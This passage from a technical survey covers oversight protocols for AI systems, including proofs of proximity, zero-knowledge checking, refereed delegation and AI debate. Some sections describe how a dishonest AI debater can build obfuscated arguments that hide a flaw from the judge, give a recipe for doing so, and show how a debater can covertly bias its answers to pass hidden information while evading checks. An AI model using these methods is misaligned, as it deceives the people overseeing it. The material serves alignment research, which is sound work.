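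### Proofs of proximity

The hash-based protocol is an argument system, so it fails against a prover who can find collisions. To get soundness against every prover, Chen and colleagues use an *interactive proof of proximity*, in which the verifier questions a prover about a long input but reads only a few places in it. The verifier accepts if the input has the claimed property, and almost certainly rejects if more than a fraction ε of the input would have to change to give it the property. It may accept or reject an input that lacks the property but needs fewer changes. The best known construction, by Rothblum and Rothblum, reads about 1/ε places, and the verifier can do all its reading at the end.

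Here the long input is the correct list of questions and answers. If the prover's claim is false, this list leads to rejection, and by robustness so does every list that differs from it in at most a fraction ε of its entries. The verifier would therefore reject if it could read the correct list. Since nobody has given it that list, it asks the prover for the entries it needs and has to check them:

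- To check an answer, it puts the question to the oracle.
- To check that a question belongs at that place in the list, it needs another proof. If the input alone determines all the questions, working them out involves no oracle, and the prover can use GKR.

This no longer works if later questions depend on earlier answers. For example, a lawyer might first mark the doubtful passages and then answer further questions only about those. Chen and colleagues sort the questions into levels, so that each question depends only on answers from lower levels. The prover can show that the questions at level 2 are right by giving a proof of proximity for the list for level 1. But this guarantees only that *some* list close to the correct one leads to these questions. Several lists might do so, so the prover could use whichever one suited the verifier's latest request.

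To prevent this, the prover sends a checksum of each level's list before the questioning starts, and every later proof must also match the checksums. The batch proofs for delegated computation use the same idea. One such checksum is the sum of the entries together with the sum of each entry times its position, both modulo a prime larger than the length of the list. For example, the lists 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1, 0, 0, 1 each differ from 1, 0, 1, 1 in one place. Their entries both add up to 2, but the weighted sums are 7 and 5. Two different lists within one change of the same list never agree on both sums, so the checksum identifies one of them. Allowing for k changes takes 2k such numbers.

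The checksums are long because they must allow for a fixed share of wrong entries. For a million questions and ε = 1%, the length that Chen and colleagues suggest is about 80% of the length of the list. At this size, the protocol reduces the number of questions to the oracle but hardly reduces how much the verifier reads. The designer can choose a smaller ε, since a computation that tolerates 1% wrong answers also tolerates 0.1%. With ε = 0.1%, the checksum is a tenth as long, but the verifier has to ask about ten times as many questions.

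In the table of resource requirements below, the computation makes ℓ queries in d levels and has circuit depth D and an input of length n. The entries leave out logarithmic factors, the length of the queries and the security parameters.

| Setting | Verifier's questions to the oracle | Verifier's time | Rounds | Sound against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, all questions known in advance | 1/ε | εℓD + 1/ε + n | D | every prover |
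| Robust, questions in d levels | d/ε | d·(εℓD + 1/ε + n) | dD | every prover |
| Robust, with a hash tree | 1/ε | 1/ε + n | constant | polynomial-time provers |
| Low-degree oracle | 1 | n | log n | polynomial-time provers |

### When the oracle is a polynomial

If the oracle is a low-degree polynomial, one question is enough, and the computation doesn't have to be robust. For example, take the oracle O(x) = x² + 1, with all arithmetic modulo 101, and a computation that asks it about 3 and then about 7. The prover encodes the questions and answers as two polynomials:

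- G(z) = 4z − 1 encodes the questions, since G(1) = 3 and G(2) = 7.
- F(z) = 16z² − 8z + 2 encodes the answers, since F(1) = 10 and F(2) = 50. It equals O(G(z)) for every z.

The prover commits to both polynomials with a scheme that lets it later open them at any point, and uses Kilian's protocol to show that the computation accepts with these questions and answers. The verifier picks a random point, say z = 5. The prover opens G(5) = 19 and F(5) = 59, and the verifier queries the oracle on 19. The oracle returns 59, so the verifier accepts.

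To claim 51 as the answer to the question 7, a prover would have to commit to a different polynomial, such as 16z² − 7z + 1. At z = 5 this equals 63, so the verifier rejects. The false polynomial can agree with the true one at no more than two of the 101 points. With a million questions, an oracle of degree 20 and a field of 2¹²⁸ elements, a false answer escapes detection with probability below 10⁻³¹, unless the prover breaks the cryptography.

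The verifier asks only about 19, a question that did not come up in the computation. In general, the verifier asks about a random field element that may not correspond to any real question, and Chen and colleagues assume that the oracle answers anyway. The owner of a database could compute such an answer from all the entries, but a person serving as the oracle would have no judgement to give. Chen and colleagues present the protocol as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn.

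### Checking a claim without seeing the evidence

Sometimes the verifier isn't allowed to see the data behind a claim. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) gives the example of an AI system that uses an employee's medical records to assess whether the employee is fit to work at heights. The employer needs to know that the conclusion is right but shouldn't receive the records, and checking the conclusion requires a physician's judgement of those records.

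A *zero-knowledge* proof convinces the verifier of a claim and reveals nothing else. Chiesa and colleagues consider a weaker requirement, *witness hiding*, which lets the verifier learn something about the confidential data, but not enough to recover it or to find other data that would support the same claim. They also let the verifier run for longer than the computation itself, so the theorem of Barbara and colleagues does not rule out such protocols. Chiesa and colleagues still prove that some computations with a random oracle have no witness-hiding argument.

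The claim in their proof is again that the table of random bits contains an all-zero row. They compare the rows to molecules and the columns to laboratory tests, where a zero means that the molecule passes the test. The prover claims to know a molecule that passes every test, and its structure is a trade secret.

Suppose that no molecule passes. A cheating prover picks a random row, pretends that it is all zeros and runs the honest prover's program. A verifier who never asks about that row can't tell this conversation from an honest one. To reject the cheating prover, the verifier must ask about the prover's row in nearly every conversation, including honest ones. But testing a molecule requires submitting its structure, so the verifier can't ask about the row without knowing its label, which is the secret.

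For large tables, the probabilities of rejecting a true claim, accepting a false one and revealing the witness must add up to at least 0.36. If the protocol makes each kind of error with probability 1%, the witness leaks with probability at least 34%. This proof could not give a much higher figure than 34%, because it counts only the tables with exactly one all-zero row, which are about 37% of all tables.

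Debate doesn't solve the problem. If both debaters know the secret, the dishonest one can reveal it to the judge. If only the debater defending the claim knows it, a single verifier could play both the opponent and the judge, so the theorem for one prover applies. Robustness doesn't solve it in general either, because even one spot-check can reveal the secret if the question contains it, as with a question about a particular molecule.

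The theorem rules out a method that works for every oracle, and it assumes that the test results are independent random bits. Real molecules with similar structures often behave alike, so a protocol for a particular kind of test might still keep the structure secret.

Chiesa and colleagues also show how to avoid the problem by changing the oracle so that it digitally signs each question and answer together. Anyone with the public key can check a signature, but only the holder of the secret key can produce one. The prover runs the computation, keeps the signed replies to itself, and gives a zero-knowledge argument that it has a complete record with valid signatures and the claimed result. Checking such a record requires no oracle calls, so standard methods can prove the claim, assuming only that collision-resistant hash functions exist. The argument is short and quick to check.

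The verifier then asks the oracle no questions, and the protocol doesn't need robustness or an honest opponent. Alessandro Chiesa and Eran Tromer used signed random oracles for short arguments in 2010. The new protocol adds secrecy and also works with other oracles. But everyone has to trust the signer to sign only genuine answers and keep the key safe, and the signer sees all the questions.

The signer must also answer every question in the computation. In Chen and colleagues' protocols, if an AI system could predict a person's answers, that person would only have to check a sample of them. But the system can't predict the person's signatures, so if a computation involved a million medical questions, a physician would have to answer them all and sign each answer. Signatures therefore save human effort only when the oracle is something like a database or a program, which can sign its answers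 automatically.

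## Bounded debaters with a fully written transcript

In the debates of the last two sections, an honest debater may need exponential time to find the winning replies. If the debaters dispute a computation that both can run, the honest one has to do little more than run it, and the judge still checks only one step.

### Two servers and one disputed step

Canetti, Riva and Rothblum developed this idea for cloud computing in *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013). A client gives the same program to two servers. At least one is honest, but the client doesn't know which. If they return the same result, the client accepts it. If they don't, the client searches for the step where the two computations part, which *Specular* (2022) describes roughly as follows:

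1. The client asks both servers for the machine's state halfway through the computation.
2. If the two states differ, the client continues with the first half. If they match, it continues with the second half.
3. After enough halvings, a single step is left. The servers agree on the state before it and disagree on the state after it.
4. The client runs this step itself and accepts the result of the server that got it right.

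A computation of 2⁴⁰ steps, about a trillion, takes 40 rounds.

The halving debate in Irving and colleagues' proposal only works if a state is short enough to write down, but a real machine's state includes its whole memory. The servers therefore send a hash of each state. In *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (2022), this hash is the root of a hash tree over the words in memory. Forty pairs of 32-byte roots come to less than 3 kilobytes. For the last step, a server reveals only the words that the step reads or changes, and the client uses the neighbouring hashes to compute the root that should result.

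The hashes have to be binding. Otherwise, a cheating server could agree to the root for the state before the disputed step and then open it to different memory contents, from which the step does lead to the state the server claims. The protocol is therefore an argument system, and any collision-resistant family of hash functions is sufficient.

The servers can also finish in fewer rounds by sending more hashes in each. In *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (2019), one party lists the hashes of the states at c points, and the other names the first one it disputes. With c = 1,024, a trillion steps take four rounds, and each list is about 32 kilobytes long. The paper also questions the assumption that one party is honest, since no one may be honest in a network where everyone follows their own interest.

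Canetti, Riva and Rothblum had already built Quin, a prototype for Windows programs, and tested it on commercial clouds. They report in *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (2011) that it was efficient for both the servers and the client.

### Alice writes out the whole computation

If the disputed step is a question to an oracle, the client can settle it by asking the oracle. In their 2024 paper on doubly-efficient debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this to supervise AI systems with very few human judgements. They consider programs of T steps, in which some steps ask a judgement oracle a yes-or-no question. They assume that the debaters can predict people's answers, so the debaters may consult the oracle freely and only the judge's questions go to real people.

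One of their examples is a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine improves learning in college students. The researcher writes a plan:

- Search the literature for studies of caffeine and learning in college students.
- Keep only randomised trials that measure final exam performance after at least six weeks and have no clear methodological flaws.
- Combine the results with a random-effects model, a statistical method that allows the true effect to vary between studies.
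- Look for factors that explain why the results differ.

The plan is the program. Whether a study has a clear flaw is a matter of judgement, so that step is a question to the oracle. Alice claims that the program's answer is yes, and Bob disputes it:

1. Alice writes out the whole computation, including her prediction of the human answer to every question.
2. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong, and to the earlier entries it depends on.
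3. The judge reads only those entries and checks the step, asking the oracle at most one question. Alice wins if the step is right.

If the answer is yes, Alice writes out the correct computation. Every step is correct, so she wins whichever step Bob points to. If the answer is no, any transcript that ends in yes must differ from the correct one somewhere. Bob runs the program himself and points to the first difference. All earlier entries are correct, so that step has correct inputs and a wrong output, and Alice loses.

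Bob has to dispute the entry where Alice made the mistake, not a later one that is false only because of it. Suppose Alice wrongly predicts that people would find a clear flaw in study 12, leaves the study out and averages the rest. Her average is wrong, but it follows from what she has written, so Bob would lose if he disputed it instead of the prediction about study 12.

Both honest strategies take about T·log T time, since each debater only has to run the program once and track positions that take log T bits to write. The judge's time is proportional to l·log T, where l is the length of a question. These guarantees hold even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power.

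This protocol doesn't require a robust computation, unlike the single-prover protocols for oracles. If one of a contract's 1,000 passages is bad, Bob names it and the judge asks one question. But Bob must be able to recognise the bad passage. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives the example of Robert Moses, an unelected official who drafted New York laws and gained great power from a few phrases whose effect the legislators didn't notice. A debate about such a law would need an opponent as skilled in law as Moses.

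In training, two AI models would play this game against each other, and people would answer only the judge's questions. After training, the debate would continue without people, and users would trust Alice's output as long as Bob didn't object. The theorem guarantees that an efficient honest strategy wins, but not that training finds it.

### What the judge saves by reading selectively

The judge needs so little time because they can open Alice's transcript at any point. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat this as part of cross-examination, which also lets everyone question separate copies of a debater. Alice must not be able to change her transcript after Bob points to a step.

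Without cross-examination, the judge has to read everything the debaters write, so a transcript of T steps would be too long. The debaters repeatedly halve the dispute, as in Irving and colleagues' proposal, and Alice writes out the machine's full state at each midpoint. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the honest debaters again need only about T·log T time and that the judge needs only a constant number of oracle questions. But the judge must read about log T full states, which takes time proportional to S·log T for a machine with S bits of memory.

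Suppose a computation takes 2⁴⁰ steps and uses a gigabyte of memory, and each question is 10,000 bits long. Ignoring constant factors, the judge reads about 40 gigabytes in the halving protocol and 50 kilobytes with cross-examination.

Even the halving protocol compares well with proofs by a single prover. In the best single-prover protocol that Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite, by Reingold and colleagues, the verifier runs in time S² times a power of log T. Whether S² can be reduced to S for a single prover is an open question.

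### Solutions that Alice supplies

The researcher might have no plan and just ask the AI system whether caffeine improves learning. Alice then starts by giving a plan and a step-by-step justification. The program becomes "check that every step of the plan and its justification is clearly correct, then carry out the plan", and the debate continues as before.

In general, this covers every problem whose solutions a polynomial-time program can check with the oracle's help. These problems form the counterpart of NP. If Alice's solution is valid, she wins by writing out the check honestly. If no solution exists, the check fails for anything she supplies, and Bob can point to the first false step in her transcript.

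The time bound for the honest Alice assumes that she already has a solution. Finding one may take far longer, and an honest Alice who can't find one will lose even if a solution exists. A win for Bob therefore shows only that Alice's proposal failed.

### Judgements that vary from person to person

People often disagree about whether a study is clearly flawed. Brown-Cohen and colleagues model this with an oracle that answers at random, as if a randomly chosen person answered each question. The program's answer is then random too. Alice claims that the answer is yes with probability at least 2/3, while Bob claims that this probability is at most 1/3.

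Bob can no longer compare Alice's transcript with the true one, because two honest runs of the program can differ. Alice therefore has to state the probability of a yes at each step, and the debaters draw the answer together:

1. Alice announces a probability, say 0.75.
2. A copy of Alice and a copy of Bob each pick a random number between 0 and 1, without seeing the other's number. Say they pick 0.62 and 0.81.
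3. The debaters add the numbers and drop any whole part, which gives 0.43. This is at most 0.75, so Alice records a yes.
4. Bob may stop the debate if he thinks the announced probability is wrong. The judge then puts the question to many people and compares the share of yes answers with Alice's figure.

If Alice drew the answers alone, she could announce honest probabilities and still record whichever answers suited her. When each debater picks a number, the result is uniformly random as long as one of them picks honestly. If Bob never stops the debate, the last entry decides who wins.

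No finite sample can show that a probability is exactly right, so small errors will remain, and together they must not change the outcome. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the program to be *K-Lipschitz*, meaning that if every probability in the oracle changes by at most δ, the program's chance of answering yes changes by less than K·δ.

Suppose two programs each ask 1,000 people a question, and everyone says no. The first program reports the answer of one person chosen at random, and the second reports whether the number of yes answers is odd. If each person instead says yes with probability 0.1%, the chance that the first program reports a yes rises from 0 to 0.1%, so its K is about 1. The chance that the second reports an odd number rises from 0 to about 43%. For programs like the second, K can be as large as the number of questions.

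The debate uses a precision parameter d = 150K, so for K = 1 the margins are as follows:

| Quantity | Formula | For K = 1, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Largest error in an honest debater's estimate | 1/(8d) | 0.08 |
| Gap from the judge's estimate at which Alice loses | 1/(4d) | 0.17 |
| Gap from Bob's estimate at which he stops the debate | 1/(2d) | 0.33 |

The judge's estimate is also within 1/(8d) of the truth with high probability, so it differs from an honest Alice's figure by less than 1/(4d), and she passes. If Bob is honest and stops the debate, Alice's figure is at least 3/(8d) from the truth, so it differs from the judge's estimate by at least 1/(4d), and she loses. Any error that Bob lets pass is smaller than 1/d. Together, these errors change the program's chance of answering yes by less than K/d, which equals 1/150.

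Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, after allowing for unlucky samples, Alice wins with probability at least 3/5 if her claim is true and at most 2/5 if it is false. Taking a majority vote over about 230 repetitions reduces both error probabilities to 1%.

In the caffeine review, suppose Alice leaves out a study and announces that 75% of people would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob stops the debate, the judge asks human raters about this study alone. With K = 1, Alice wins if between about 74.8% and 75.2% of them see the flaw.

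To get this precision, the judge asks 192·d²·ln 100 people, or about 20 million for K = 1. Hoeffding's inequality shows that about 3.3 million would be enough. The number grows with K², and K is often larger than 1. Suppose a program takes a majority vote among many people, and 60% of people would say yes. A shift of just over ten percentage points can then reverse the result, so K is about 10 and the judge needs 100 times as many answers.

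The number of judgements doesn't grow with T, but each run of the program involves at most T questions, so at these constants the debate saves human effort only for programs with millions of questions. For a review of 5,000 studies, having people answer every question would take much less effort. A practical version would need far looser margins than the proof uses. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also checked the theorem in Lean, with slightly different rules and constants, and they advise readers to trust the Lean constants if in doubt.

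Random answers account for disagreement between people but not for mistakes that most people share. If most raters overlook the same flaw, a debater who predicts their answers correctly wins. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate still works when the oracle is wrong on some questions, or when debaters can predict its answers only approximately.

### Winning while passing on other information

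The margins also leave Alice some freedom. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) show in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that she can use it for a purpose of her own. In a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe, for example, Alice might correctly argue that it is, but choose evidence that also hints that neglected maintenance caused the damage, even though nobody asked her to assess the cause.

In their model, Alice knows the answer to a hidden yes-or-no question. She estimates each probability honestly, then raises it by a small amount Δ if the hidden answer is yes and lowers it by Δ if the answer is no. If Δ is below 1/(16d), an honest Bob almost never objects, and Alice's chance of winning stays within about 1.3 percentage points of the program's chance of answering yes. But the recorded answers are slightly biased in one direction throughout the debate. Holland and colleagues prove that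 the information they carry about the hidden answer grows at least in proportion to Δ²·T, until it reaches a constant fraction of the total information about that answer.

For K = 1, the limit on Δ is about 0.04 percentage points, so Δ²·T reaches 1 only after nearly six million steps. The result also requires that Bob is honest, that the hidden answer is uncertain beforehand, and that every step has a probability between 1% and 99%. A step with a certain outcome cannot be biased. In the deterministic debate, the true transcript is unique, so Alice has this kind of freedom only if she can choose between several valid solutions.

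Holland and colleagues measure how much information the transcript contains, which may be more than a human judge could extract. The judge would need to know roughly what the unbiased probabilities were to read the signal. The result doesn't show that the debate reaches wrong verdicts, and the experiments needed to tell whether trained models would behave this way haven't been done.

As a partial remedy, Bob may also object to a persistent bias over the last W steps. The judge then samples all W steps and adds up the differences between Alice's figures and the human answers. With this check, an Alice whose figures have a constant bias of at least 1/(d·√W) wins with probability at most 1/150, while an honest Alice with a true claim wins with probability at least 3/5.

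W must be 256 to catch a bias of 1/(16d). With K = 1, the judge would need about 11 billion human answers for one such objection. The test also sums signed errors, so Alice could probably evade it by changing the direction of her bias in a pattern the reader knows. Holland and colleagues claim only that the remedy limits the strategy they studied.

### The length of the transcript

All these protocols apply to claims that a person with enough time could check by reading the whole transcript. Alice must therefore write out every step in a form that people can judge, even though the judge will look at only one step.

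An AI system may reach its answer in far fewer steps than people would need to judge a justification for it. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers a model that has learned fast rules of thumb in training, while a justification in steps that people can judge might be as long as the model's entire training data. If human judgement and the model's reasoning are both ordinary computations, theorists expect a human-judgeable version to be at most polynomially longer than the model's reasoning. That could still be too long for an honest Alice to write out. If the length is squared, for example, ten million steps become a transcript of 10¹⁴ entries. She could write only the short version and expand whichever step Bob disputes, but Bob would then have to know which step is wrong.

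## The obfuscated argument: a flaw both sides know of and neither can find

In a *recursive debate*, such as the one about counting primes, Alice splits her claim into subclaims, then splits only the one Bob disputes, and so on until the judge can settle what is left. If every claim has q subclaims and the splitting goes d levels deep, the complete argument ends in qᵈ small questions, called *leaves*. A debate that visits every leaf needs qᵈ oracle queries, as *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) notes. With ten subclaims per claim and six levels, that is a million queries, whereas a recursive debate writes out 60 subclaims and checks one leaf.

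In an interview with Filan (2021), Beth Barnes, who had worked on debate at OpenAI, explained why the judge can assess the whole tree by checking one leaf. Bob searches the tree for a flaw, so if he ends up at a sound leaf, the judge can infer that there is no flaw. This assumes that Bob can find a flaw whenever there is one. An *obfuscated argument* breaks this assumption, because both debaters know it is flawed but neither can feasibly locate the flaw. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that dishonest debaters could often construct such arguments and that the two researchers had no remedy.

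### A number with a hidden factor

Suppose Alice claims that 8051 is prime. It equals 83 × 97, but neither she nor Bob knows that. Bob does know that 8051 isn't prime, because he has run a quick test. For any prime p other than 2, dividing 2ᵖ⁻¹ by p leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2⁸⁰⁵⁰ by 8051 leaves 2274, a remainder Bob can work out with about a dozen squarings. So 8051 isn't prime, but nobody knows a general way to find a number's factors from such a remainder.

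A number that isn't prime has a factor no larger than its square root, which is just under 90 here. Alice therefore argues that no number from 2 to 45 divides 8051, and that no number from 46 to 89 does. Whichever range Bob disputes, she splits it again. To expose her, he has to pick the false half every time:

| Disputed range | Alice's two halves | False half |
|---|---|---|
| 2–89 | 2–45 and 46–89 | 46–89 |
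| 46–89 | 46–67 and 68–89 | 68–89 |
| 68–89 | 68–78 and 79–89 | 79–89 |
| 79–89 | 79–84 and 85–89 | 79–84 |
| 79–84 | 79–81 and 82–84 | 82–84 |
| 82–84 | 82 and 83–84 | 83–84 |
| 83–84 | 83 and 84 | 83 |

If Bob guesses, he reaches 83 with probability 1/128. Once he chooses a wrong range, everything Alice still has to defend is true. If he disputes the range 2–45, for example, he might end up at 31, and the judge will find that 31 doesn't divide 8051.

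With a number this small, Bob could try all 88 candidates. Barnes and Christiano use RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a factoring challenge. A laptop can show in a fraction of a second that it isn't prime, but theorists believe finding its factors is infeasible. Alice places each split so that the smaller factor seems equally likely to be on either side. It takes about 1,000 splits to reach a range the judge can check, so Bob's chance of guessing right every time is about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. If he could reliably pick the false half, he could do so 1,000 times and find the factor, so picking correctly is as hard as factoring.

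Alice doesn't know the factors either, and she doesn't need to, because she only splits ranges. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, define the problem as one where the dishonest strategy takes little computation but the honest opponent has to solve an intractable problem to beat it.

### The same objection to a correct proof

Bob can still truthfully object that one of Alice's two claims must be false, although he can't tell which. The judge could let him win on that basis, but then a dishonest Bob could defeat correct arguments by making the same objection.

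In Barnes and Christiano's example, an honest Alice argues that RSA-2048 has prime factors smaller than itself because a certain test shows it. She supports the test with a lemma and a proof that the lemma makes the test reliable. A dishonest Bob replies that one of these two steps must be wrong, but he doesn't know which. As the debaters expand the disputed steps, the judge sees almost the same thing whether the argument is a correct proof or an obfuscated one. The step that the judge finally checks is always right in the correct proof, and in the obfuscated argument it is wrong only in the very rare case where the debaters happen to find a factor.

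A judge who sides with Alice whenever the last step holds will accept obfuscated arguments, but siding with Bob whenever he insists there is a flaw would mean rejecting every long proof. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) describes obfuscation as a way for a dishonest debater to force a draw.

Random checks are little help when only one leaf in a million is false. A judge who could check most of the leaves wouldn't need a recursive debate. Barnes and Christiano point out that, in that case, both debaters could write out their entire proofs and a model trained to imitate a human could check every step.

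They don't expect factoring itself to defeat a real debate. The honest debater might persuade the judge that errors in the proof about the test would be much easier to find than the factors of RSA-2048. Bob's failure to find an error would then be evidence that the proof is right, but his failure to find a factor would show nothing. The problem is harder when the correct argument is also long and the honest debater can't show that a flaw in it would be easy to find.

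### Spreading one flaw over many steps

Barnes and Christiano also give a construction from logic that works for any false claim P. Alice picks a statement Q that neither debater can decide, and offers two steps:

1. If Q is true, then P is true.
2. If step 1 is true, then P is true.

Together these steps imply P. In logic, an "if … then" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. Since P is false, step 1 is false if Q is true, and step 2 is false if Q is false. So exactly one step is wrong, but Bob can't tell which without knowing whether Q is true.

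Alice can defend each step in the same way, using a new undecided statement each time. A true step splits into two true ones, and a false step into one true and one false. After 20 rounds she has about a million steps, exactly one of which is false. This shows how a flaw can be hidden among many steps, but it isn't a complete debate strategy because it doesn't specify how a judge would settle the final steps.

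For arguments in ordinary language, Barnes and Christiano give a looser recipe:

1. Start with the answer you have to defend, whether or not it is true.
2. Find a related subclaim that is probably true if your answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong.
3. Make sure the subclaim sounds like something an honest debater would say, and that it would help your case even if it were false and everyone assumed it was true.
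4. Argue that the subclaim is true and that your answer follows from it.
5. Do the same for the subclaim, and keep going.

After many rounds, Alice is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to derive the false answer easily.

### The debates between people

The evidence that this works outside mathematics comes from the physics debates at OpenAI, though Barnes told Filan that "experiments is a slightly strong word" for them. People who knew a lot of physics played the AI systems and argued before judges who knew little. The debate questions came from the book *Thinking Physics* and were short and confusing but needed little mathematics. One was whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with an air bubble inside it melts.

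Barnes and colleagues wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with a debate. They first hired judges through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, but worried that the workers rushed. Even smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate weren't reliable. Later, they screened paid judges with a short test. Candidates had to answer all five critical reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong, so that the debate problems would still be hard for them.

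The researchers also made the rules stricter. In each round, both debaters supported their position with two to four claims, in at most 250 characters, and objected to parts of the other's argument. One contested objection became the subject of the next round, and the judge decided the debate based on the last round. To be cautious, the researchers let the dishonest debater choose which objection to pursue. These rules and cross-examination dealt with evasive and ambiguous answers, but not with arguments too big for either debater to understand.

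As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they were studying. They published example trees for three problems, about an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. At the early branches, it was unclear which half contained the mistake, and they saw no easy way to find it without looking at every node.

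For comparison, they also drew two trees for honest arguments. Each had about 30 nodes with less than half of it expanded. At the leaves, the debaters' probabilities differed by at most about 100% against 96%. Doubts this small compound over many steps. If 30 independent steps each have a 96% chance of being right, the chance that all are right is only 29%. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater at a leaf, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

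Barnes and Christiano gave no success rates for these arguments. When a reader asked whether they had asked other experts to find the flaws in the transcripts, the reply was "Not systematically". The trees show that knowledgeable people can build arguments whose flaws look hard to find, but we don't know how often an equally skilled opponent would find them. Barnes and Christiano were also less sure that obfuscation gave dishonest debaters much extra help in free-text debates, where they already had many other ways to confuse the judge.

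### Why bounded debaters reach only MA

The theorems about PSPACE and NEXP assume debaters with unlimited computing power, which Barnes and Christiano never expected real debaters to have. They had hoped that AI systems could represent enormous arguments compactly and unpack only the part in dispute. They now consider this too optimistic. In their comparison with complexity theory, if the debaters run in polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in MA.

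This limit follows from a simulation. Suppose both honest strategies run in polynomial time, perhaps with a solution that Alice receives in advance. A verifier who has that solution can simulate the whole debate alone by running both strategies and the judge. If the claim is true, the honest Alice wins. If it is false, the honest Bob wins whatever solution Alice received, because his strategy beats every opponent. The solution is therefore the kind of certificate that MA requires.

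Even inside MA, debate can save the judge a great deal of work, as the protocol with a fully written transcript does, because the debaters can compute for much longer than the judge. One reader suggested that each debater write out a complete argument and quote from the other's. The reply was that this works, and that debate would probably look much like this in practice, but only for arguments short enough to write down. Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate may verify arguments too large for people to follow unaided, but these arguments may still have to be small compared with the computation used in training.

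They see two kinds of argument that can be trusted. One is small enough for the debaters to find a single flaw. The other is robust, so a false conclusion would take many wrong steps, and a random search would find one. They believe many important decisions can't be justified with either kind. Experts are often justified in being 90% confident of an answer even when they couldn't write out, in a reasonable time, an argument that a layperson could verify step by step. Their confidence may rest on experience that they can't put into the argument.

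### A second oracle for the debaters

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* models this gap by adding to the judgement oracle a second oracle, which represents what the AI systems have learned. Both can answer yes, no or "don't know". The second gives the same answer as the first whenever the first answers yes or no, and it also answers yes or no to some questions where the first answers "don't know". Any of its answers can be worked out in a longer series of steps that people can judge.

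Suppose a computation takes a million steps with the second oracle, and replacing any one of the oracle's answers takes another million steps that people can judge. A transcript that people could check throughout would have up to 10¹² steps. A recursive debate seems to need only two million:

1. Alice writes out the million-step computation, including the second oracle's answers.
2. Bob points to one answer that he says is wrong.
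3. Alice writes out the million steps behind that answer.
4. Bob points to one of these steps, and the judge checks it with at most one question to the judgement oracle.

With k levels, the debaters write k million steps instead of a million to the power k.

The saving disappears if Alice builds her computation from questions to which the second oracle would reply "don't know", and answers each one yes or no anyway. If exactly one answer is wrong, neither debater knows which, and Bob has to work through all 10¹² steps to be sure of finding it. For example, given a product of two large primes, Alice can divide the possible factors into a million intervals and claim for each one that the oracle finds no factor in it, and at most two of these claims are false.

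### Challenging Alice with planted solutions

Bob might do better by showing that Alice can't answer questions of this kind. In the factoring case, he can secretly choose two primes, multiply them and ask a copy of Alice that hasn't seen the debate whether the product has a factor in a certain interval. If the copy wrongly says no, Bob can continue the debate on his own number and win, because he knows its factors.

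This works in general only if Bob can create problems together with their solutions, and Alice can't tell these problems from the ones that come up in the debate. If he picks his primes in a slightly unusual way, the copy may notice and truthfully reply that it doesn't know. Bob then has to go back to the original transcript.

Not every problem allows a planted solution. For example, a problem might give a random string x and ask for a string w such that a cryptographic hash of x and w together is all zeros. Bob can't create a solved example, because finding even one suitable pair is hard. If the target is also random, rather than fixed at all zeros, he can easily plant a solution by picking x and w at random, hashing them and announcing the result as the target.

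Requiring that each problem come up about as often as its opposite is one way to try to guarantee this freedom, but it would call for answers that no polynomial-time debater is likely to have, because the opposite of an easy problem can be hard. Under this requirement, Bob would pick an input and a proposed solution at random and ask whichever of the two problems the solution solves. For example, it is easy to decide whether a network has a route of at most a given length between two points that visits no point twice, but deciding whether it has such a route *longer* than a given length is NP-hard.

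A reader raised a simpler objection, that Alice's copy can always say it doesn't know. The reply conceded that repeated refusals would count against her only if Bob's problems were provably about as hard as hers, and that nobody knew how to formalise this similarity in difficulty. In later proposals, Brown-Cohen and colleagues ask Bob to give probabilities instead of finding a flaw, and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* relies on sampling subclaims.

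### Whether a judge could recognise these arguments

Barnes and Christiano considered two features that might let the rules identify and ban obfuscated arguments, but honest arguments can have both. The first is that the argument isn't the debater's reason for holding the belief, and the second is that it is long, with many steps that must all be right. An honest debater may reach an answer by intuition and then have to justify it with a long chain of steps that a layperson can follow. An expert may sense that an argument takes a needlessly messy approach, but this doesn't help unless the expert can explain the suspicion to the judge. Experts can also miss flaws, as mathematicians did when they believed some incorrect proofs for years.

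One commenter on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* was more hopeful, because an obfuscated argument has to spread its chance of error over many leaves. This is easy with factors but may be hard, perhaps recognisably so, for most subjects. The commenter suggested trying to build an obfuscated argument against a primality test, to see whether anything prevents it. The reply was that weaker forms are common. For instance, when someone asks for the best option, Alice can offer the best she has found so far while suspecting that more work would turn up a better one. A Bob with more computing time can usually expose this, whereas with factoring, extra time makes no difference until he finds a factor.

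The objection is therefore somewhat convincing for the mathematical examples, because a judge could learn to spot their unusual structure. It is weaker for the physics trees, because nobody has proposed a test that a judge could apply to them. But the physics trees are also the examples whose flaws nobody has systematically tried to find. In 2025, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* still listed obfuscated arguments as an area of active research.

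### Tests with language models

Recent experiments with language models are relevant to parts of the problem. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) used strong models as debaters and weaker ones as judges on tasks in code, logic and mathematics. They compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues without an opponent. Debate did better only when the judge was above a certain ability level. One successful pairing used Claude Opus 4.6 as the debater and Opus 4.5 as the judge.

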